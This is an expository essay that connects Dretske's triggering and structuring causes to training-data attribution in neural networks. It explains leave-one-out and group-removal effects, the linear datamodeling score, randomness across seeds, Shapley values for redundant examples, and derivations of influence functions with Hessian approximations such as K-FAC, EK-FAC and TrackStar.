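# Training-data attribution as a test of structuring-cause explanations of model behavior

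## Triggering and structuring causes, and where they sit in a trained network

Training-data attribution studies how particular training examples contributed to a trained model's behavior. Its methods estimate how the model would have behaved if its training data had been different, for example if one document or ten thousand had been missing. These estimates also bear on an older question in the philosophy of mind about what explains the behavior of anything that learns.

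The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential answer to that question in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished a behavior's triggering cause, which sets it off on a given occasion, from its structuring cause, which made the system such that this trigger has this effect. He held that in animals that learn, the structuring cause lies in their learning history. This is hard to check because nobody can raise the same animal again with a different history. Engineers can run this kind of test on a neural network by training it again from the same starting point with changed data.

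### Two causes of one piece of behavior

Dretske began from a worry about ordinary explanations of behavior. A man walks to the kitchen and, when asked why, says he wanted a drink and thought there was a beer in the fridge. But his legs moved because his muscles contracted, and his muscles contracted because of impulses from his nervous system. A complete biological account could presumably cover this whole sequence without mentioning beer or beliefs about beer. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives the fullest short account of how Dretske tried to keep both explanations.

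Dretske first distinguishes behavior from bodily movement. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves much as it would if the rat had pressed the lever, but the rat has done nothing. In real behavior, the cause of the movement lies inside the animal. Dretske therefore defines behavior as the process of an internal state C causing a movement M, with M as the output of that process. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, connects this to the difference between "My arm rose", which reports an event that can happen without anyone raising the arm, and "I raised my arm", which reports a causal process ending in that event.

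We can ask two different why-questions about a process. Lockery and Stich illustrate them with an odd house where the garage door opens when the day gets warmer. The triggering explanation is that the heat bent a strip of metal in the wall thermostat, the strip closed a circuit, and current reached the door's motor. An engineer could add any amount of detail to this explanation, but it still wouldn't tell a visitor why the thermostat controls the garage door, when most thermostats control a furnace. Perhaps the owner found that an open door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or thought it would be funny. In Dretske's terms, the visitor is asking for a structuring cause, which explains how the system came to have this arrangement rather than another.

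Dretske kept the distinction for the rest of his career and gave it a short handbook chapter, *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (Dretske, 2010). *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines triggering causes as events or conditions that an effect regularly follows, and structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and "hardware and programming conditions" are the structuring causes.

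The definition and the example do not quite match. By the definition, a structuring cause is an event, such as somebody writing the driver software, but a hardware condition sounds more like the present state of the machine, which such events produced. In Ludwig's clearer version, the falling temperature triggers the thermostat's turning on the heater, and "a certain person's movements some time in the past" caused it to turn on the heater rather than the washing machine. The installer's work caused the present wiring, which is a background condition that the trigger needs to have its effect. Ludwig concludes that an event is a structuring cause only relative to some type of effect and some background condition, and that the same event is an ordinary triggering cause of something else, namely the wiring. From here on, "structuring cause" refers to the past event, and the resulting arrangement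 has its own name.

### Indication and recruitment

The scheme so far doesn't involve meaning, which was Dretske's real subject. He observed that a soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but the same sounds would shatter it even if they meant nothing. He feared that beliefs might be like that, with a brain state moving the legs through its electrical and chemical properties while its content (there is beer in the fridge) has no effect. He wanted to show that content makes a causal difference, and he looked for that difference in structuring causes. A passage from *Explaining Behavior* that appears in *Dretske and the causality of reasons* compares a thermostat with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. Her entrance is the trigger. It produces an internal state in the duke that represents her entrance, and that state makes him stand. Dretske wrote there that someone who asks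 for the duke's reasons is "always looking for a structuring cause", that is, for why that representation has this effect and no other.

To avoid assuming meaning at the outset, Dretske started from a simpler relation, which he called indication. One state of affairs indicates another when the two go together reliably. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, whether or not anyone reads the ring. One state can also indicate more than one thing. Lockery and Stich note that if the tree stood in dry country, the same ring also indicates a year of unusual rain.

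How reliable the link must be depends on the formulation. Lockery and Stich speak of strong correlation. Ludwig gives the strict version, in which a state S indicates that s is F only if

P(s is F | S, background conditions) = 1.

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) had likewise tied the information in a signal to the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. On the strict reading, a signal indicates that s is F only if s is F. Beliefs can be wrong, so indication is not enough for belief.

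Learning can turn a state that only indicates a condition into a cause of behavior. For example, a rat in a box gets food only when it presses a lever while a light is on. At the start, some internal state of the rat (probably several) already indicates that the light is on, but none of these states makes the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, the state that indicates the light begins to cause pressing. The rat also has indicators of other conditions, but the light's indicator comes to control pressing because the food depended on the light. Dretske called this recruitment. In the sentence that Lockery and Stich quote from him, C is "recruited as a cause of M because of what it indicates about F", where F is the external condition, here the light being on.

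Recruitment gives C the function of indicating F, and for Dretske an indicator with such a function is a representation. The state can fail at this function. If the light-state now occurs in a dark box, perhaps because of static in the visual system, the rat presses and the state has misrepresented the rat's surroundings. Before the training, the same event would have been neither right nor wrong. Dretske treated the recruited state as a belief, or at least a primitive relative of one. Ludwig describes desire for a result R, in Dretske's account, as the system's tendency to build a link between an indicator and a movement when the movement leads to R.

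Dretske requires learning because the thermostat's indication of temperature explains its control of the furnace only through an engineer's beliefs and aims, which are the kind of thing he was trying to explain. The engineer connected the thermostat's strip to the furnace knowing that the strip indicates temperature. No one made the corresponding connection in the rat, since the experimenter arranges when food comes but does not touch the rat's wiring. Dretske also denied explanatory power to indicator functions that come from natural selection, a restriction that Laurier rejects in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle*.

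If the account succeeds, it resolves the original worry. As Pacherie explains in *Metaphysical worries*, the physical and psychological explanations no longer compete, because they explain different things. Nerve impulses explain why the body moved at that moment. The meaning of the internal state explains why, in such circumstances, the body makes this kind of movement rather than another. Many philosophers, including Ludwig, have doubted that the account succeeds, but the distinction between the two causes can hold even if the theory of belief that Dretske built on it fails.

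Lockery and Stich support their explanation of the rat's behavior with a counterfactual, which is the most important feature of the case for what follows. If the reward had not depended on the light, the light's indicator would not have become connected to the movement. The counterfactual describes how the animal would behave now if its past had been different.

### What training does to a network

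A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it; a large language model has billions of them. When the network receives an input, it computes its way through the layers, and the intermediate numbers it produces are its activations. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The activations are computed anew for each input, but the weights stay the same unless someone trains the network further.

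Training changes the weights by means of a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output on an example lies from the output that the example calls for. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(zₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights after t steps, zₜ is the training example (in practice a small batch), L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The weights start at random values, and the order of the examples is usually random as well. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. Two runs on identical data with different seeds end in different weights, and the resulting models can give different outputs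 for particular inputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that engineers save partway through a run. A series of checkpoints records the network's past at intervals, and no one has a comparable record for a rat.

### The scheme applied to a network

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asked whether artificial networks meet Dretske's conditions, which he condensed to three: an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and this learning happens partly because of the correlation. His test case was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activation comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Weights through which that pattern raises the probability of the label "panda" tend to survive further training because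 the pattern correlates with pandas. Butlin concluded that AlexNet satisfies all of Dretske's conditions.

For the last layer of such a network the arithmetic can be written out. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i, let pⱼ be the probability that the network gives to category j, and let yⱼ be 1 if j is the correct label and 0 if it is not. With the usual loss for classification, a gradient step on one picture changes the weight from unit i to category j by

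Δwᵢⱼ = η · aᵢ · (yⱼ − pⱼ).

Suppose unit i is active mainly when the picture contains a panda. On panda pictures, aᵢ is large and (yⱼ − pⱼ) is positive for the category "panda", so the weight to that category grows. When the unit is active on a picture of something else, yⱼ is 0, the bracket is negative, and the weight shrinks. Over many pictures, the unit acquires a strong link to "panda" if its activity correlated with that label in the training set. If the labelers had called every panda a raccoon, the same rule would have linked the unit to "raccoon". This is recruitment in Dretske's sense, or something very close to it, because the correlation appears in the rule that builds the connection.

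A language model learns in much the same way. It predicts the next token of a text, and training updates its weights based on the difference between the prediction and the actual token. For example, a model might receive "The keys to the cabinet" and give a high probability to "are" and a low one to "is". The scheme might then apply as follows.

| Role in Dretske's scheme | Rat in the box | Language model |
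|---|---|---|
| Triggering cause | The light goes on | The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" |
| Condition F | The light's being on | The subject's being plural |
| Internal state C | A state that indicates the light | An activation pattern that indicates a plural subject |
| Output M | Pressing the lever | High probability for "are" |
| Arrangement that resulted | Changed connections in the brain | The weights |
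| Candidate structuring cause | Food that came only when the light was on | Training on texts in which plural verbs followed plural subjects |

The weights are a product of the structuring, not its cause. A run of gradient steps produced them, and the training data had their influence through those steps. The weights do help explain the model's answer, since with other weights it would have answered "is". But they explain it in the way that the wire from the thermostat explains the opening of the garage door. The wire is part of how the trigger gets its effect, and someone who asks why the door is on that circuit already knows about the wire.

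Butlin gives an example of how two systems with different training histories can behave the same way. Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards that depend on what its outputs lead to, so the system can learn to do something useless now that leads to a reward later. Engineers can then record what the trained system does in each situation and train a second network to copy it by supervised learning, in which each example comes with its correct output. The copy may behave exactly like the original, but the original produces its outputs because they led to reward, while the copy produces them because they matched the record. Comparing only what the two systems now do would then reveal no difference, even though their structuring explanations differ.

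Networks fit Dretske's rat example well but imperfectly. In the rat, the indicator exists before training and only its effects change. A network that starts from random weights has little that indicates pandas or plural subjects in any usable way. Gradient steps change the early layers along with the late ones, so they create the indicator while connecting it to an output. A structuring explanation of such a network has to cover both the indicator's creation and its connection to the output. Dretske's picture fits better when a developer briefly fine-tunes a model that has already learned a great deal, since much of what fine-tuning connects to new outputs was there beforehand.

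Indication in networks is also a matter of degree. An activation pattern is unlikely to occur with pandas and nothing else, so the strict definition, which requires a probability of one, would disqualify nearly every candidate for C unless the background conditions ruled out the exceptions. The correlational reading fits networks better, but it has the same problem as in the tree ring example. If most of the panda pictures also contain bamboo, a unit that responds to bamboo will gain a link to "panda" by the same arithmetic. The claim that C came to cause M because it indicated F singles out one F from everything that occurred with C during training, but the weight update does not determine which one.

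The training data are only part of the history that shaped the weights. The seed, the order of the examples, the loss function and the network design also shaped them, and a change in any of these might have changed the output. Ludwig points out that structuring causes are relative to background conditions, so a claim that certain texts made the model prefer "are" takes the rest of the training procedure as given. Developers commonly stop updating a model before they release it, and from then on a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Butlin argues that frozen systems of this kind still produce their outputs as a result of their past learning. The two causes are unusually easy to separate in these systems because the structuring ended before the trigger arrived. In an animal that goes on learning, each trial is a trigger and may also help structure the animal's response in the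 next trial.

The claim that matters for training data is that a network's internal states came to have their effects because of what occurred together in the training examples. This claim doesn't require a language model to have beliefs or be an agent. A garage door's opening has a structuring cause, though the door is not an agent. Butlin concludes that meeting Dretske's conditions is not enough for agency, and that models trained only to predict text are not agents. Dretske would probably have denied that language models have beliefs. Butlin notes with some surprise that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that genuine intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing cannot be the product of learning. Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks only five years earlier.

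The counterfactual about the rat suggests a way to test that claim for a particular behavior. Researchers can remove or alter the examples that supposedly structured the behavior, retrain with everything else the same, and see whether the behavior changes. For a large model, each run takes a lot of compute, and a full answer might require thousands of runs, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result without retraining. Experiments can determine whether those estimates agree with actual retraining.

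It is less obvious how an explanation of this kind relates to the explanation of one output on one occasion. Without using the training data, a researcher can hold the finished model's weights fixed and trace how the words "The keys" led through particular activations to a high probability for "are". Dretske's explanations seem to pass over the single occasion. In *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, Figdor (2003) reports that many critics faulted him for explaining why a type of state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know what the content of a state contributes each time it causes a particular movement. Training-data attribution complicates the contrast, because researchers can use its methods to investigate which parts of the training history a single output, for a single prompt, depended on.

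## What it means to say that a training example caused a behavior

Suppose a language model gives "are" a probability of 0.90 after the words "The keys to the cabinet". Saying that a particular training document contributed to this output means comparing the model with the one the same training procedure would have produced without that document. If that second model gives "are" a probability of 0.88, the document raised the probability by 0.02. Attribution methods estimate differences of this kind.

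### The quantity that attribution methods estimate

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, divides machine learning into three steps: choosing the training data, running a learning algorithm on it, and measuring something about the resulting model.

A vector w represents the data, with one entry for each of n possible examples. The learning algorithm multiplies the loss on example i by the data weight wᵢ. A data weight of 1 includes the example as usual, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 halves its contribution to a gradient step. Researchers choose the data weights before training, unlike the network's own weights, which training produces.

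The learning algorithm A turns w into a trained network. A covers everything about training apart from the data, such as the network's design, the loss function, the step size and the number of steps. The measurement φ turns the trained network into a single number, for example its loss on one test example or the probability it gives to "are" after one prompt. Together they make the function

f(w) = φ(A(w)),

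which leads directly from a choice of data to a measured behavior. If A only fits a straight line to some points, a computer can evaluate f almost instantly. For a large language model, each value of f costs a training run. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore define an attribution method as a function f̂ that is fast to compute and comes close to f.

Let **1** be the vector in which every data weight is 1, so that f(**1**) is the behavior after training on the full dataset. Let **1**₋ᵢ be the same vector with a 0 for example i. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

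f(**1**) − f(**1**₋ᵢ).

The group-removal effect of a set of examples G is f(**1**) − f(**1**₋G), where **1**₋G gives every example in G a data weight of 0. If the measurement φ is the probability of "are", a positive effect means that the examples in G raised that probability. If φ is a loss, a positive effect means that they made the model worse on the test case.

Retraining gives the true value of either effect. Researchers set the data weights, run A again and measure the new network. They can't afford to do this for every example in a large dataset, so they check attribution methods on a sample of datasets, most often with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw m random subsets of the training data, each missing the same fraction of the examples, say 1%. They train a model on each subset and measure φ, and they also compute the method's prediction for each subset. The score is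 the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

LDS = ρ( [f̂(w⁽¹⁾), …, f̂(w⁽ᵐ⁾)], [f(w⁽¹⁾), …, f(w⁽ᵐ⁾)] ).

The LDS depends only on how a method ranks the subsets. A correct ranking scores 1, and random guesses score about 0. If four retrained models have losses of 2.10, 2.11, 2.13 and 2.18, a method that predicts 1, 2, 3 and 9 scores 1, although every predicted loss is badly wrong.

Testing on random subsets also limits what a high score can support. Deleting a random 1% of the data removes about 1% of the sentences in which a plural verb follows a plural subject. But the claim that these sentences taught the model to prefer "are" is about what would happen if nearly all of them were removed. A method could predict the effects of random deletions well and still be wrong about the effect of removing those sentences.

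### Why the difference is a causal effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a standard for causal claims that is common among statisticians and that the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. If X causes Y, then changing X in the right way changes Y. The way matters because, for example, barometer readings change along with storms when air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. Woodward calls the right kind of change an intervention. It takes full control of X's value, affects Y only through X, and leaves Y's other causes as they were. It also shares no causes with Y, except any that affect Y only through X.

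Removing an example and retraining can meet these conditions if done carefully. Comparing two released models, only one of which trained on a certain set of documents, usually doesn't meet them, because the developers will have changed other things between the releases. Even deleting a single document can have side effects. The later documents may all move up a place, which changes the batches, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the deleted document's content. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem in medicine, where patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of the drug in it. Setting the document's data weight to 0 avoids this problem, because the document keeps its place in the batch but adds nothing to the gradient step.

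In a deterministic system, the causal effect on Y of changing X is the difference between the values Y would take if we intervened to set X to one value or the other, with the same background circumstances. The leave-one-out effect has this form, where X is whether the example is in the training set, Y is the measured behavior, and the background is the rest of the data and everything in A. Ludwig's point that an event is a structuring cause only relative to background conditions matters in practice because the same document may have a large effect in one dataset and none in another.

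By this standard, an absence can also be a cause. A gardener's failure to water a plant caused its death if watering would have kept it alive. A model might answer a question wrongly because its training data lacked any document on the subject. Researchers could test this by raising the data weight of a suitable document from 0 to 1. Some philosophers would not count the missing document as a cause, because they hold that a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, must connect a cause to its effect.

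### Contributing to an output and supporting it

"Attribution" also commonly means finding a text that supports what a model wrote. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A source corroborates an output if, for instance, it contains the same words or logically implies the output. Contributive attribution instead requires the source to be in the training data, and compares the model with one trained without that source.

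Corroboration doesn't depend on the model. If two models both answer that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers, an astronomy page with that figure supports both answers equally, even if neither model trained on the page. Conversely, a document may contribute to an output that it doesn't resemble. Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods sometimes pick out training texts whose content seems irrelevant to the output. Such a result may be a mistake, but it may also be correct, because the definition of f doesn't involve resemblance. Worledge and colleagues also suggest that a source that matches an output exactly and contributed heavily to it could be a sign of memorization.

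Some methods called training-data attribution don't estimate the retraining counterfactual either. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, from the documentation for the quanda software toolkit, distinguishes methods that estimate the effect of removing examples and retraining from other kinds. Some of these others add up how much each example reduced the loss during training, and others search for training examples that the model treats as similar to the test case. A similarity search may find good candidates for causes, but only retraining, or a reliable estimate of its effect, can show that they made a difference.

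The choice of φ also determines which behavior the researchers are explaining. Attribution methods have typically measured the loss on the original output, and Worledge and colleagues object that the loss ignores meaning. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers", but without some source it would have answered "3,475,000 meters". The loss on the original answer might have changed a great deal, although the model would still be making the same claim. If it would instead have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", it would no longer be making the original claim. They propose a measurement that registers a contribution only in the second case, which is closer to what most people mean when they ask why a model gave an answer. The practical advantage of the loss is that it can register effects too small to change the answer's meaning.

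### Randomness in training

The definitions so far assume that A always produces the same network from the same data. Since the random seed also affects the result, f(w) is really a random quantity. Let E[f(w)] be its average over seeds. The expected squared error of a prediction f̂(w) then splits into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term on the right the reducible error. A better method can make it smaller, and it is zero when the method predicts the average exactly. The second term, the irreducible error, is the variance between runs on the same data. It doesn't contain f̂, so no attribution method can reduce it.

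For example, suppose half of all training runs on some dataset give "are" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.85. The best prediction is 0.90, with a reducible error of zero and an irreducible error of 0.0025. This prediction exactly matches the learning algorithm's average output but is off by 0.05 for every model the algorithm produces.

Researchers studying one particular model can remove the randomness by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. The irreducible error is then zero, and the question becomes how this model would have behaved with different training data. They point out that this is harder than predicting averages, because someone with perfect predictions for each seed could average them to get perfect predictions for the learning algorithm, but could not recover the individual predictions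 from the average.

Dretske's explanation of the rat concerns that rat's own history, so single-model attribution matches it more closely. But a difference in a single run can mislead. Ilyas and Engstrom observe that many standard training procedures are not smooth, meaning that a small change to a data weight may make the output jump unpredictably instead of changing it roughly in proportion. Removing a document might then turn "are" into "is" in this run, but so might removing almost any other document. The document would count as a cause by Woodward's standard, but this would reveal little about what the model had learned from it. An effect that persists on average over many seeds is much less likely to be an accident of this kind.

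*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the data affect the whole spread of results. It treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution over models, which the training data determine. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the distribution of φ with the example in the data and the distribution without it. One can measure this difference by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

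These measures can identify different examples. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more across the retrained models. They also looked for images of handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance of a small network's output while hardly changing its mean. When they retrained without those images, the variance changed as predicted.

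Whether a training example that leaves the mean unchanged can be a cause depends on how one defines causal effects in a system that involves chance. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares expected values, so under it such an example has no effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines the effect of setting X to some value as the whole distribution that Y would then have. If a document pushes half of the runs towards "are" and the other half equally far towards "is", it has an effect in Pearl's sense. His definition seems better for attribution, since the document changed what most individual models would do.

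Randomness also makes leave-one-out effects very hard to check. Earlier researchers found that attribution methods often fail to predict the result of retraining without a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that these failures don't show the methods to be wrong, because the effect of one example can be tiny compared with the noise between runs. For example, suppose the probability of "are" varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one document raises its average by 0.001. For the measured effect to be twice its standard error, researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the document and another 80,000 without it.

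Removing larger groups usually gives a stronger signal, which is one reason to test methods with the LDS. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret the standard LDS as a test of how well a method ranks sets of examples by their effect on the mean. They also propose versions that use other measures of distributional influence, which ranked training examples differently in their preliminary experiments.

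### Redundant examples

Even with no randomness, the leave-one-out effect can be zero for an example that plainly had something to do with the behavior. Suppose documents a and b are copies, either is enough to teach the model some fact, and nothing else in the data bears on that fact. Let f be 1 if the trained model states the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The middle column of the table gives f for the four possible training runs. The last column gives f for a different pair of documents, which teach the fact only in combination, for instance because each contains half of it.

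| | Either document is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| f with a and b | 1 | 1 |
| f with a only | 1 | 0 |
| f with b only | 1 | 0 |
| f with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of a | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of b | 0 | 1 |
| Group-removal effect of a and b | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each document | ½ | ½ |

When the training data contains two copies of a document, removing one may change nothing while removing both eliminates the behavior. The leave-one-out effects then add up to 0, although the effect of the pair is 1. When the behavior depends on having both of two documents, removing either one eliminates it, so the leave-one-out effects add up to 2, twice the effect of the pair.

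The Shapley value is a way of sharing out the total so that the shares always add up. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members, and Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). Imagine adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time and noting how much f changes when example i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

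sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over all sets S of examples that don't include i, and f(S) is the behavior after training on S alone. The two copies, a and b, can be added in only two orders. In either order, the first copy raises f from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each copy therefore gets ½, and with a thousand copies each would get a thousandth.

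This is a reasonable way to divide a payment between two authors, but it describes poorly what either document did, because no retraining run in the table changes f by ½. The value is also ½ when the model needs both documents, so the Shapley values alone don't show whether deleting a would remove the behavior or leave it unchanged. Computing them exactly also requires 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, one for each subset.

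A cause need not be necessary for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives an example in which Billy and Suzy both have a grudge against a neighbor. Billy says he will throw a rock at the neighbor's window, so Suzy stays at home. Billy's throw breaks the window, but if Billy had held no grudge, Suzy would have broken it. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it.

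Something similar can happen when a model trains on two copies of a document. Gradient steps on the last layer shrink as the network's probability for the correct output approaches 1. If the first copy raises that probability close to 1 and the network doesn't forget, the second copy hardly changes the weights. The first copy then caused most of the learning in this run, though the second would have had the larger effect if the first had been absent. Yet the two have the same leave-one-out effect and the same Shapley value, because both quantities depend only on the results of finished training runs. One would have to look at what happened during the run to distinguish the copies' roles.

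Woodward's framework addresses part of the problem by combining interventions. *Causation and Manipulability* describes a geneticist who suspects that a second group of genes takes over whenever the first is inactive. She switches the second group off, then varies the first and watches whether the trait changes. Researchers can do the same with the copies by leaving b out of the data and comparing training runs with and without a. The behavior now depends on a, so a can produce it. Four training runs cover every combination of two documents. For large datasets, researchers have to choose which combinations to try.

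Redundancy is probably normal for behavior as general as verb agreement. A model may have been trained on millions of sentences in which a plural verb follows a plural subject, and removing any one of them would hardly change it. For a behavior like this, the plausible structuring cause is training on the whole class of sentences, and the relevant quantity is the group-removal effect. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, almost all known attribution methods are additive, meaning that they score each example and predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores. Additive scores fail even for the two copies. If each copy gets a score of 1 because it can teach the fact alone, the predicted effect of removing both is 2 instead of 1, and if each gets 0 because the other copy would make up for its loss, the predicted effect is 0.

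## Influence functions

Finding one leave-one-out effect exactly takes a full training run. An influence function replaces that run with a derivative, the rate at which the behavior changes as one example's data weight moves away from 1. Assuming the behavior keeps changing at a constant rate until the weight reaches 0 gives an estimate of the effect. The statistician Frank Hampel described the technique in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

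### The derivation

Suppose training finds the weights θ* that minimize the average loss J over n examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; θ).

Now give one example, zₘ, a little extra weight ε. The best weights become a function of ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(zₘ; θ).

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's term in the average, which is the same as changing its data weight from 1 to 0.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

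∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₘ; θ*(ε)) = 0.

Because the left side stays at zero as ε changes, its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(zₘ; θ*) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how J curves around the minimum. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ; θ*).

The last step goes from the weights to the measured behavior φ. By the chain rule, the influence of zₘ on φ is

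I(zₘ) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ; θ*).

Removing the example should therefore change φ by about −I(zₘ)/n.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(zₘ; θ*), with the minus sign, is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but barely at all where it curves steeply, because even a small move there would make the model much worse on other examples. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the effect as favoring influence on a specific concept over changes that disturb the model broadly. The remaining factor, ∇φ, measures how much the behavior depends on the weights that moved. If φ is the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a document has no influence when it moves only weights that don't affect this probability.

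Computing ∇φᵀH⁻¹ first saves a great deal of work, because researchers need to do it only once per query, meaning the output they want to explain. For each training example, they then need only its gradient and one dot product.

### Fitting a constant to three numbers

The smallest useful example is a model with one weight, c, that always predicts c. We fit it to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(c − y)² on each number y. The total loss is lowest when c is their average, 5.

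To estimate how removing the 9 changes c, we set φ = c, so ∇φ = 1. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is c − y = 5 − 9 = −4. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so H = 1. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4, and with n = 3 the predicted change is −4/3. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives their average, 3, so the true change is −2.

Here the exact answer for any ε is easy to write down:

c(ε) − 5 = 4ε / (1 + ε).

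The influence estimate keeps the 4ε and ignores the denominator, which is the curvature of the loss after the change. Because the estimate uses the derivative at ε = 0, it assumes the curvature stays at its original value of 1. The 9 pulled c upward, but it also contributed a third of the curvature. Removing it lowers the curvature to 2/3, so c moves one and a half times as far as the estimate predicts.

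| Number removed | Influence estimate | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +1/3 | +0.5 |
| 9 | −4/3 | −2 |

Every estimate is two thirds of the true change, an error that would not affect the LDS. For a single example, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so the error shrinks toward zero as the number of examples n grows. For a group of k examples the factor is n/(n − k), so if 90% of the examples are removed, the true change is ten times the estimate.

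In a large model, the formula's accuracy for removing a group of training examples depends on the group's share of the curvature in the directions of its gradient. Sentences with plural subjects may be a modest part of a corpus and still supply most of the curvature in the weights that handle verb agreement. The formula could then badly underestimate the effect of removing all of them.

### Replacing the Hessian

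A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which no one can store or invert. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that multiply vectors by the Hessian without writing it out. These methods can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and researchers have to repeat them for every query.

The Hessian of a real network may also have negative curvature, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions around the current weights. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of models that combine images and text, reports that an iterative solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early, which made the influence estimates unstable.

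Most researchers therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix G instead of H. G includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature. Researchers also add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix can always be inverted. This is called damping, and it makes the estimated movements smaller. In the example of the three numbers, λ = 1 would halve the predicted change, from −4/3 to −2/3.

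G is as large as H, so it needs an approximation too. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the fact that a layer's gradient at each token position is a product of the layer's input activations and the gradient arriving at its outputs, as in the rule for the last layer of an image classifier. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that the two factors vary independently. It therefore needs only two matrices per layer, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have 17 million in total.

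EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one again from data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to scale influence functions from models with about 300 million weights to one with 52 billion.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which compresses gradients before correcting for curvature. It uses a random projection to reduce each gradient to 65,536 numbers and estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. The estimate includes gradients from the test queries, which reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those that come from the wording of a question template. Finally, TrackStar scales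 every gradient to length 1, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank too high. The scaled scores can rank examples but no longer predict how much the behavior would change.

Replacing H with the identity matrix takes the least computation. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, with no correction for curvature.

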